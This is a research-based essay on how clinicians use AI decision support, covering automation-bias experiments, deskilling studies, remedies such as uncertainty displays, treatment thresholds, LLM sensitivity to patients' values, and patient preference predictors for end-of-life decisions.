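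In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that the five tasks are only steps towards better health. He draws on the history of quality improvement in hospitals, where doing better on measurable steps often failed to help patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failure did not. His general point is sound, but the trial supports it only weakly, because its result is compatible with a worthwhile reduction in treatment failures. The trial also tested clinical officers with AI, so it can't show how AI alone would have done. Emanuel and his co-authors could cite the audit in their favour, since the panel thought that officers were wasting good advice.

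The main professional bodies in the United States reject the essay's conclusion. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". This position is about who should be in charge, and it would need further support if AI alone proved safer for some task. The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists physicians. Both organisations represent physicians, so they have an interest in the answer.

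In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the association's chief executive, replied to the essay. He doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. His first point limits what the essay can prove, because an AI could be better at all five tasks and still leave out much of what physicians do, but it doesn't show that a physician should check the AI's work on those five. Patients may well answer no to his second question, but that could change if they learned that the LLM missed fewer heart attacks.

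## What do clinicians do when advice is wrong or withheld?

A clinician's check on an AI's advice is most useful when the advice is wrong and can do the most damage. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, points out that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Automation bias is one reason. It is hard to study on a ward because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so researchers mostly put wrong advice into written cases and observe how clinicians respond.

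If wrong advice misleads people, withholding doubtful advice seems sensible, but this works only if clinicians then decide as well as they would have without the software.

### An experiment with wrong and withheld scores

Jabbour and colleagues tested both wrong and withheld advice in their 2025 experiment, where the words "the model defers to you" could replace a score. The participants were 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Of these, 191 were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure and included the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or some combination. Participants decided whether to give antibiotics,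 diuretics and steroids.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores and 134 to see only some of them. In three of these six cases, at least one of the model's predictions was probably wrong.

The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The researchers compared them with the true diagnoses and chose 28 to withhold: 14 for pneumonia, 8 for heart failure and 6 for COPD. They deliberately included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, because a real system would sometimes withhold good advice. Of the other 107 predictions, which every clinician with AI saw, about 91% were correct. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians react to a nearly ideal rule for withholding predictions.

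These are the results for the 28 doubtful predictions:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the wrong scores significantly lowered accuracy and significantly increased both missed and unneeded treatments. When the model withheld its scores, accuracy did not differ significantly from that without AI, but clinicians still missed significantly more treatments. The significance tests compared each AI condition only with no AI, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain than the harm from wrong scores. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain part of the decline, though it wouldn't explain why unneeded treatment rose in only one of the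 two groups.

Withholding the scores removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment and none of the extra missed treatment. Whether that is a good result depends on how bad each error is. Take 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't, and suppose that missing a needed treatment is ten times as bad as giving an unneeded one. Without AI, the harm adds up to 31 × 10 + 40 = 350. With the wrong scores on screen it is 465, and with the scores withheld it is 461. On these assumptions, hiding the wrong advice hardly helps, and clinicians would have done much better if the software had never been there. (This applies only to the predictions that were mostly wrong. The other 107 were mostly right and could have helped.)

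Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Or the scores that were shown may have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. If the 78-year-old woman's screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and none for pneumonia, her doctor might prescribe diuretics and think the diagnosis is complete. But nearly half of the older patients in the Paris emergency department had several causes of respiratory failure at once.

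This is a problem for handover rules such as CoDoC's, whose developers assumed that clinicians would decide after a handover the same way they had without AI. It may be a smaller problem when the model answers only one question. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A hospital could try withholding all three scores whenever one is doubtful, or showing the doubtful score with a warning, but Jabbour and colleagues tested neither.

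Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points when the model withheld scores, compared with 13 points among the others. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not test the difference for significance. Only 78 participants had used decision support before, and 37 of them were in the group with withheld scores. The experienced participants were also more often older, male and physicians, and any of these differences could explain the result. They had also missed more treatments than the others to begin with (35% compared with 30%), which left less room for a rise.

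### Physicians given faulty LLM advice

Jabbour's participants saw bare scores, whereas an LLM gives a diagnosis and reasons in fluent sentences. Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues studied physicians' use of LLM advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

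Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the researchers altered the advice in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the altered cases averaged about 28 points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the faulty-advice group.

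Physicians didn't have to look at the recommendations, yet those given faulty advice did worse than those whose advice was good in every case. Telling clinicians they may ignore the software is evidently not much protection. But part of that gap is the help the first group didn't get, and because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone.

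Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu raised a different objection in *Trust, scrutiny, or collaboration?*, a 2026 commentary in *NEJM AI*. They argue that any inaccurate information would produce the same effect. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result or a misleading referral letter will also make more mistakes, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that physicians defer to machines in particular, researchers would have to give another group the same wrong advice and attribute it to a colleague.

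This criticism of the explanation is fair, but the result is no less worrying, because the written cases contained the facts that contradicted the faulty advice and the physicians often failed to use them. The criticism does affect the choice of remedy. Warning physicians about software should help if they trust it too much because it is software. But if a colleague's letter would mislead them just as easily, the warning may do little, and it would be better to improve the advice or make its errors easier to spot.

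### Labels that patients' recoveries contradicted

In Qazi's trial, each case was separate and the physicians never learned whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop believing a faulty system after they have used it for a while and seen how their patients do. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no relation to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the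 second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients given it | 89% | 56% |
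| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients given it | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and they rated a useless drug almost as highly as a useful one. Their treatment decisions help explain this. In the second experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled "high sensitivity" and saw about 16 recover. She gave it to about 11 of the other 30 and saw about 8 recover, so twice as many treated patients recovered in the first group. To find out that the drug was useless and the label wrong, she would have had to notice that about 5 of the 7 untreated patients in that group also recovered. She had few such patients to learn from because the label led her to treat most of the group.

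Believing the labels was less clearly a mistake. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be reasonable for a doctor who has no other knowledge of a disease. The case for this is stronger than they suggest, because a typical physician in the first experiment treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. The difference between the two recovery rates therefore had a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so her results could not rule out that the AI was partly right. The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. If she pooled all 60 patients, the margin of error for the drug's effect would extend about 23 points either side of zero, well below a rating of 47 or 68.

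The researchers had already run a similar experiment with members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since people seem to follow a plausible label wherever it comes from. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different. The physicians' general attitudes to AI also made no clear difference to how they used the drug.

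In practice, doctors know more about their patients than a label, and the participants' profession was self-reported. But doctors on a ward rarely see outcomes as quickly and clearly as these physicians did. If people can't detect a bad classification from 60 immediate results, a hospital shouldn't count on its staff to notice one from scattered follow-up appointments. It can instead compare outcomes across thousands of patients, which is how researchers found that the cost-based software overlooked sicker Black patients.

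### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

In these experiments the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that arose in normal use of the first, push-button version of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 visits, comparing the clinician's first notes, the LLM's response and the final notes.

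They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, 37 of them a major safety concern. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48, so all or part of it reached the final notes in 67 cases (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Of the responses, 99% agreed with local guidelines, so agreement with guidelines evidently doesn't make advice safe for a particular patient. Some errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The LLM read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

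Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. In 62% of visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the LLM. The reviewers found safety concerns in the first notes of 547 visits, and the LLM's advice fully or partly removed a risk in 118 visits.

That comparison needs some care. In about a third of the harmful responses, the LLM had left out a critical diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, the final notes would omit it too, and reviewers could count this as adopting the advice even though the clinician hadn't deferred to the LLM. Removing a risk is also harder, because the LLM has to detect it and the clinician then has to rewrite the plan. In absolute terms, the tool helped reduce risks in 118 visits and may have added them in 67, so it could well have done more good than harm even while clinicians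 handled its errors badly. The later randomised trial of a newer version found no sign of harm to patients.

### How often wrong advice does harm

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists were much more resistant to wrong advice. They made 5,264 diagnoses with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong answer in only 12 cases, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

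In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 31 times (65%).

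How much damage this does depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose clinicians working alone would get 80% of the cases the system gets wrong right, and that they give up a right answer a third of the time when the system contradicts it. Over 1,000 cases, a system that is wrong half the time, as it was for Qazi's second group, would lead them to give up about 133 right answers. A system that is wrong 2% of the time would lead them to give up about 5. Experiments with planted errors therefore measure how easily clinicians are misled, but greatly overstate how often an accurate system would mislead them.

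If the system becomes more accurate, though, a doctor who meets one error in every 50 cases has little reason to keep looking for errors and little practice at finding them. She may then give in to wrong advice more often than the assumed third of the time.

### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch an error, or take over a case that the software leaves to her, only if she can still do the work herself. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

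In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). It also reports that, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

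If the AI caused this, three months of using it led doctors to find adenomas in about 6 fewer patients in every 100 when they worked without it. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. Detection could have changed with the season or for some other unrelated reason, and the patients may have differed too. For example, once a centre has an AI system, staff may prefer to use it for the patients most likely to have growths, leaving lower-risk patients to be examined without it.

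A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
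| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. (The 36.3% looks like an improvement, but it disappears when the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations.)

The Norwegian trial had a better design because it followed the same doctors forward through a planned sequence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall of 11% to 24% would be compatible with both studies. Polyps of 5 mm are easier to see than the smallest adenomas, so a slight loss of attention might not show. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the practice they had gained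 over the two years could have hidden a loss. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have depended on it.

Both studies measured a visual task over months, so neither can show what happens to a young doctor who has no earlier skill to lose because they have never had to list the causes of breathlessness without an LLM.

### Remedies and their measured effects

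The simplest proposal is for clinicians to commit to their own answer before they see the advice. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group. Everett and colleagues randomised the order and found no clear difference in overall scores, although most of the AI's advice was good. The benefit of answering first is therefore unproven. Answering first does leave a record of what the clinician thought, which a hospital can use to count how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

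Even less evidence supports training. The physicians in Qazi's study had all received 20 hours of it and were still misled. Because the study had no untrained group, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. Medical schools are starting to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot on diagnosis. It notes that there is little research on automation bias at this stage of training.

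In an earlier randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used written cases and deliberately biased predictions to test whether explanations help doctors catch wrong advice by letting them check the reasoning. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

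Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which members of the public became about 21% less accurate when an LLM gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance increased with clinical experience. This is encouraging, but it does not show that explanations helped clinicians find errors.

Citations are a more promising kind of explanation because a doctor can follow them to a source. In the CORA study, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer thought at least one citation supported it, compared with 66% otherwise. Physicians who had been wrong also adopted CORA's correct answer more often when they thought a citation supported it (77% compared with 34%). But citations also misled physicians when CORA was wrong. Those who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases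 when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

These last numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because doctors have reason to trust a signal that is usually right, and that trust makes its errors harder to catch. Hospitals could reduce the problem by checking whether the cited passages support the answers, instead of leaving this to doctors during a clinic.

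Showing uncertainty is the remedy with the best direct evidence. Qazi's group tested it in a follow-up to its first trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and every physician received faulty advice in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, which was averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

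Using other models for the rating was probably wise, since *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites several studies in which medical models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. But the researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other LLMs may be good at spotting planted errors and much worse at spotting ones they would make themselves. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which worked.

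The bigger uncertainty is whether the effect would hold in a clinic where errors are rare. Suppose a warning light comes on for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the light comes on 450 times, 400 of them justified. If only 30 are wrong, it comes on 121 times, 24 of them justified. Four out of five warnings would be false alarms, and clinicians already override about half of their prescription alerts.

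## Which decisions turn on what patients and clinicians will accept?

A doctor can confirm that a probability is correct and applies to her patient and still not know whether to treat him. She also needs to know how much good the treatment would do if he has the disease, how much harm if he doesn't, and how he feels about each.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published a method for turning a probability into a decision. The doctor treats if the probability of disease is above a threshold and withholds treatment if it is below. The threshold depends on two quantities:

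- B, the benefit, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it.
- H, the harm, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it.

If *p* is the probability of disease, treatment has an expected benefit of *p* × B and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × H. It is worth treating when the benefit is larger than the harm, which happens when

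p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units.

In a hypothetical case, a mother of young children and a concert violinist have both had surgery for the same cancer. A well-calibrated model gives each of them a 20% chance that some cancer remains. Chemotherapy could destroy it, but can leave lasting numbness in the fingers. The mother judges the harm of unnecessary chemotherapy to be a ninth of the benefit of treating remaining cancer. The violinist, who could lose her career, judges it to be a third.

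| | Mother | Violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to benefit | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Threshold | 1/10 = 10% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Benefit in 100 such patients (20 have cancer) | 20 × 9 = 180 | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Harm in 100 such patients (80 do not) | 80 × 1 = 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Decision at 20% | Treat | Do not treat |

Both decisions are right. A better model might change the estimate to 15% or 23%, but the two women should still choose differently.

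But a good test could bring them to the same decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the method to testing by using two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first between them. Suppose a harmless blood test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A positive result would raise the probability from 20% to 67%, and a negative one would lower it to 5%. Both women would want chemotherapy after a positive result and refuse it after a negative one. Better information can therefore reduce the number of decisions that depend on values.

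It can't eliminate them, because the 78-year-old woman might refuse a ventilator even if her prognosis were certain.

Software that displays "treat" instead of a probability such as "20%" has already applied some ratio of harm to benefit. Unless the patient was asked, someone else chose that ratio. A rule for handing decisions to clinicians similarly needs a fixed weight for each kind of error.

### Values built into a ranking

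In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. Watson took details such as age, cancer stage and other illnesses from the patient's record, searched medical journals and textbooks, and listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended).

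The treatment ranking relied on statistics for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. Doctors could look up each treatment's side effects, but these did not determine the order. McDougall describes the underlying value as maximising lifespan, which is not quite the same as disease-free survival. A patient who cares most about avoiding side effects might disagree with ranking treatments by either.

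Which treatment is better can depend on how the patient values time with severe side effects. In an invented example, treatment A gives a patient 24 months to live, 8 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives her 20 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A ranks first on survival. If she thinks a month with severe side effects is worth half an ordinary month, A still ranks first, because it is worth 20 ordinary months and B is worth 19. B ranks first if she values such a month at less than a third of an ordinary month. If she thinks it is worth nothing, for example, B is worth 18 ordinary months and A is worth 16.

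McDougall objects that such rankings rest on values that are not the patient's own. She also warns that a ranked list can look like the right answer, so doctor and patient may not realise there is a value judgement to make. She thinks the patient's wishes should shape the ranking from the start, so discussing them once the list exists is not enough. She proposes "value-flexible" systems that would do this. Such systems might even improve on current practice, since many doctors rarely ask patients about their goals.

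The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had criticised one version of one product. Machine learning can take patients' values as input, and he thinks it is better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. He also distinguishes Watson's advice from the decision, which the doctor and patient still made. He argues that if it is wrong to show patients a pre-ranked list of treatments, doctors have always been in the wrong, because they also come to the conversation with a preferred treatment.

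That last point is fair, but it doesn't justify the ranking. A patient can ask her doctor why he prefers treatment A, and he can say he was thinking about survival. She can't get that explanation from a ranked list unless its designers have disclosed what it maximises. The distinction between advice and decisions also protects patients less than Di Nucci suggests, because clinicians often follow advice that contradicts the facts in front of them.

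McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that she had described opportunities as well as risks. She and Di Nucci agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both want systems that can respond to patients' values. Di Nucci does worry, however, that mixing those values into the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Software could avoid this by keeping the medical estimates separate from the patient's values. It could show the expected survival and side effects of each treatment, then let the patient change how much each counts and see whether the ranking of treatments changes.

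### Do language models respond to patients' values?

Di Nucci's claim is now testable, because anyone can tell an LLM what a patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four LLMs two written cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. He added either one of twelve statements by the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

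| | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but often changed their recommendations only a little or not in the expected direction. A doctor therefore can't assume that her patient's wishes affected the advice just because it acknowledges them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differed by 1.5 points before the patient had expressed any wishes, which supports McDougall. A hospital that changes its LLM may change the values in the advice without noticing.

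Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of patients' values. Making it list the values before reasoning did not help. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four out of eight (50%) to five (62.5%).

This was a pilot study, and its numbers are rough. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked the ratings. A rating that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, which limits how much it can change for a patient who wants less treatment. Nobody established how much each recommendation should have changed. The mother's and the violinist's preferences lead to different decisions at 20% but the same one at 5% or 40%, so an unchanged recommendation is sometimes correct.

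### Predicting the wishes of patients who can't speak

All of this assumes the patient can say what she wants. If carbon dioxide builds up in the 78-year-old woman's blood, she may become too drowsy to answer, and her doctor will probably ask her daughter about the ventilator. The daughter is supposed to choose what her mother would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. If nobody knows what the patient would have chosen, the usual alternative is to do what is best for her. Few people leave written instructions, and those instructions may not cover the situation that arises.

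Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, reviewed studies that asked patients and their relatives the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. The review covered 16 studies and found 68% agreement, according to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). Relatives whom the patient had chosen as decision makers did no better than those who would have had the role by default.

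People also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question. The lowest figures are partly due to strict marking. Many questions asked for a rating of importance on a four-point scale, and "important" counted as wrong if the partner had chosen "very important". On average, people matched their partner's answer exactly on 5.1 of 11 such questions, but got the general direction right on 8.6.

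In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about characteristics such as their age, education, religion and attitudes, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Wendler had suggested the basic idea in 2007 with Shalowitz and Garrett-Mayer.

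*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, was the first published test of a machine-learning version. It used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in a medical record, and a third also used information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

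The best model would get only about 7 more patients in 100 right than assuming that everyone wants resuscitation. In the sample studied by Meier and colleagues, 63.3% of people wanted it, so that assumption would have been right about 63% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the model's sample overlaps with this one but is not identical to it.

A model that predicts patients' wishes correctly 70% of the time would also rarely change what doctors do. Suppose that failing to resuscitate someone who wanted it is four times as bad as resuscitating someone who didn't. Doctors should then attempt resuscitation unless the chance that the patient wanted it is below 20%, and a model with this accuracy will seldom justify an estimate that low.

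People's answers to other questions are easier to predict, but a model adds little in those cases. In the Swiss sample, 94.6% of people would refuse life-prolonging measures if they lost capacity and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. A doctor who has read the survey can predict this without software. It is harder to recognise the one person in twenty who would want to continue.

### A predictor trained on one person

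People can also object that predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people is disrespectful, even when the prediction is accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor could therefore infer from a Black woman's race that she would want resuscitation, when she might have had her own reasons to refuse it.

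*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann, Rid, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) proposes to solve this by training an LLM further on material from the patient's life, which could include emails, past treatment decisions, questionnaire answers, and choices in exercises designed to reveal what someone values. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on similar women might predict that she would refuse it, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it. The personalized predictor could also estimate how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

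The proposal has drawn more than fifteen published responses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer them, and the main disagreements are these:

- **Whether it would capture the individual.** Starke and Jox point out that an LLM might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. This would be a serious failure, because the person with unusual wishes is the one who most needs a personal predictor. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly the model reflects the patient's own material, and that only experiments can show whether this works.
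- **Whether the material is honest.** People post a flattering version of their lives online. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that people may also give socially acceptable answers when a doctor asks about their wishes.
- **Whether anyone could check it.** If the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. The same is true of a relative's guess, so the practical test is to compare both with the answers of people who can still speak for themselves.
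- **How accurate it has to be.** Critics argue that a predictor used to overrule relatives or settle their disputes should be clearly better than they are. Earp and colleagues think that one with similar accuracy could still help patients who have no relatives, or relieve families who find the responsibility distressing.

It is reasonable to compare the predictor with relatives instead of with perfection, but as of April 2026 nobody had completed and formally tested a full prototype. Even a perfect record of someone's past wishes would sometimes mislead, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Relatives have the same problem, although a relative who saw the patient last week may know about a change that isn't in her emails.

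The most useful output might be evidence instead of a prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine the software finding an old email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family and doctor could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it, which they could not do with a prediction such as "72% likely to refuse".

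### Clinicians misjudge patients' wishes too

Clinicians should not be left to make these decisions on the assumption that they know what patients want. Meier and colleagues cite evidence that relatives, although they make errors, may predict patients' wishes more accurately than physicians do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which the orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. Clinicians can also misjudge which outcomes patients fear. In another study in the review, most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as bad as death or worse.

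The mismatch also affects software, since a model trained on past orders would learn what hospitals did instead of what patients had asked for.

Clinicians have an advantage over decision support because they can ask patients what they will accept. If a patient can still speak, a conversation with her gives better evidence than any prediction, and she can ask what a ventilator feels like or change her mind as they talk. But this only helps if clinicians ask, and the physicians who met actors posing as patients missed about half of the hints about the patients' circumstances.

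### Software that prompts the conversation

Christopher Manz and colleagues tested whether software could prompt clinicians to talk with patients about serious illness. They ran a randomised trial at cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system and published the first results in 2020. An algorithm used patients' records to estimate their risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly email that compared their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. On the day of each appointment, the clinician got a text reminder unless they had removed that patient from the list. Groups of clinics started receiving the prompts at different times, in random order.

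Among high-risk patients, the rate of recorded conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, among patients who died, the share who had received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. There was no clear effect on hospice enrolment or intensive care.

The algorithm estimated who might die soon, which aggregated data can help with, but it was still up to the clinician and patient to discuss what the patient wanted. This also makes prediction errors less harmful. If the algorithm flags someone who lives for another ten years, she has a difficult conversation earlier than she needed to. If doctors used the prediction to decide whether to offer treatment, she could die because of the same error.

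Clinicians in the trial received predictions, comparisons with colleagues and reminders together, so the comparisons might have caused much of the prompts' effect. Most high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation, and a record doesn't show whether the conversation was any good. Less drug treatment near death is an improvement only if those patients wanted less, and these figures cannot show whether they did.

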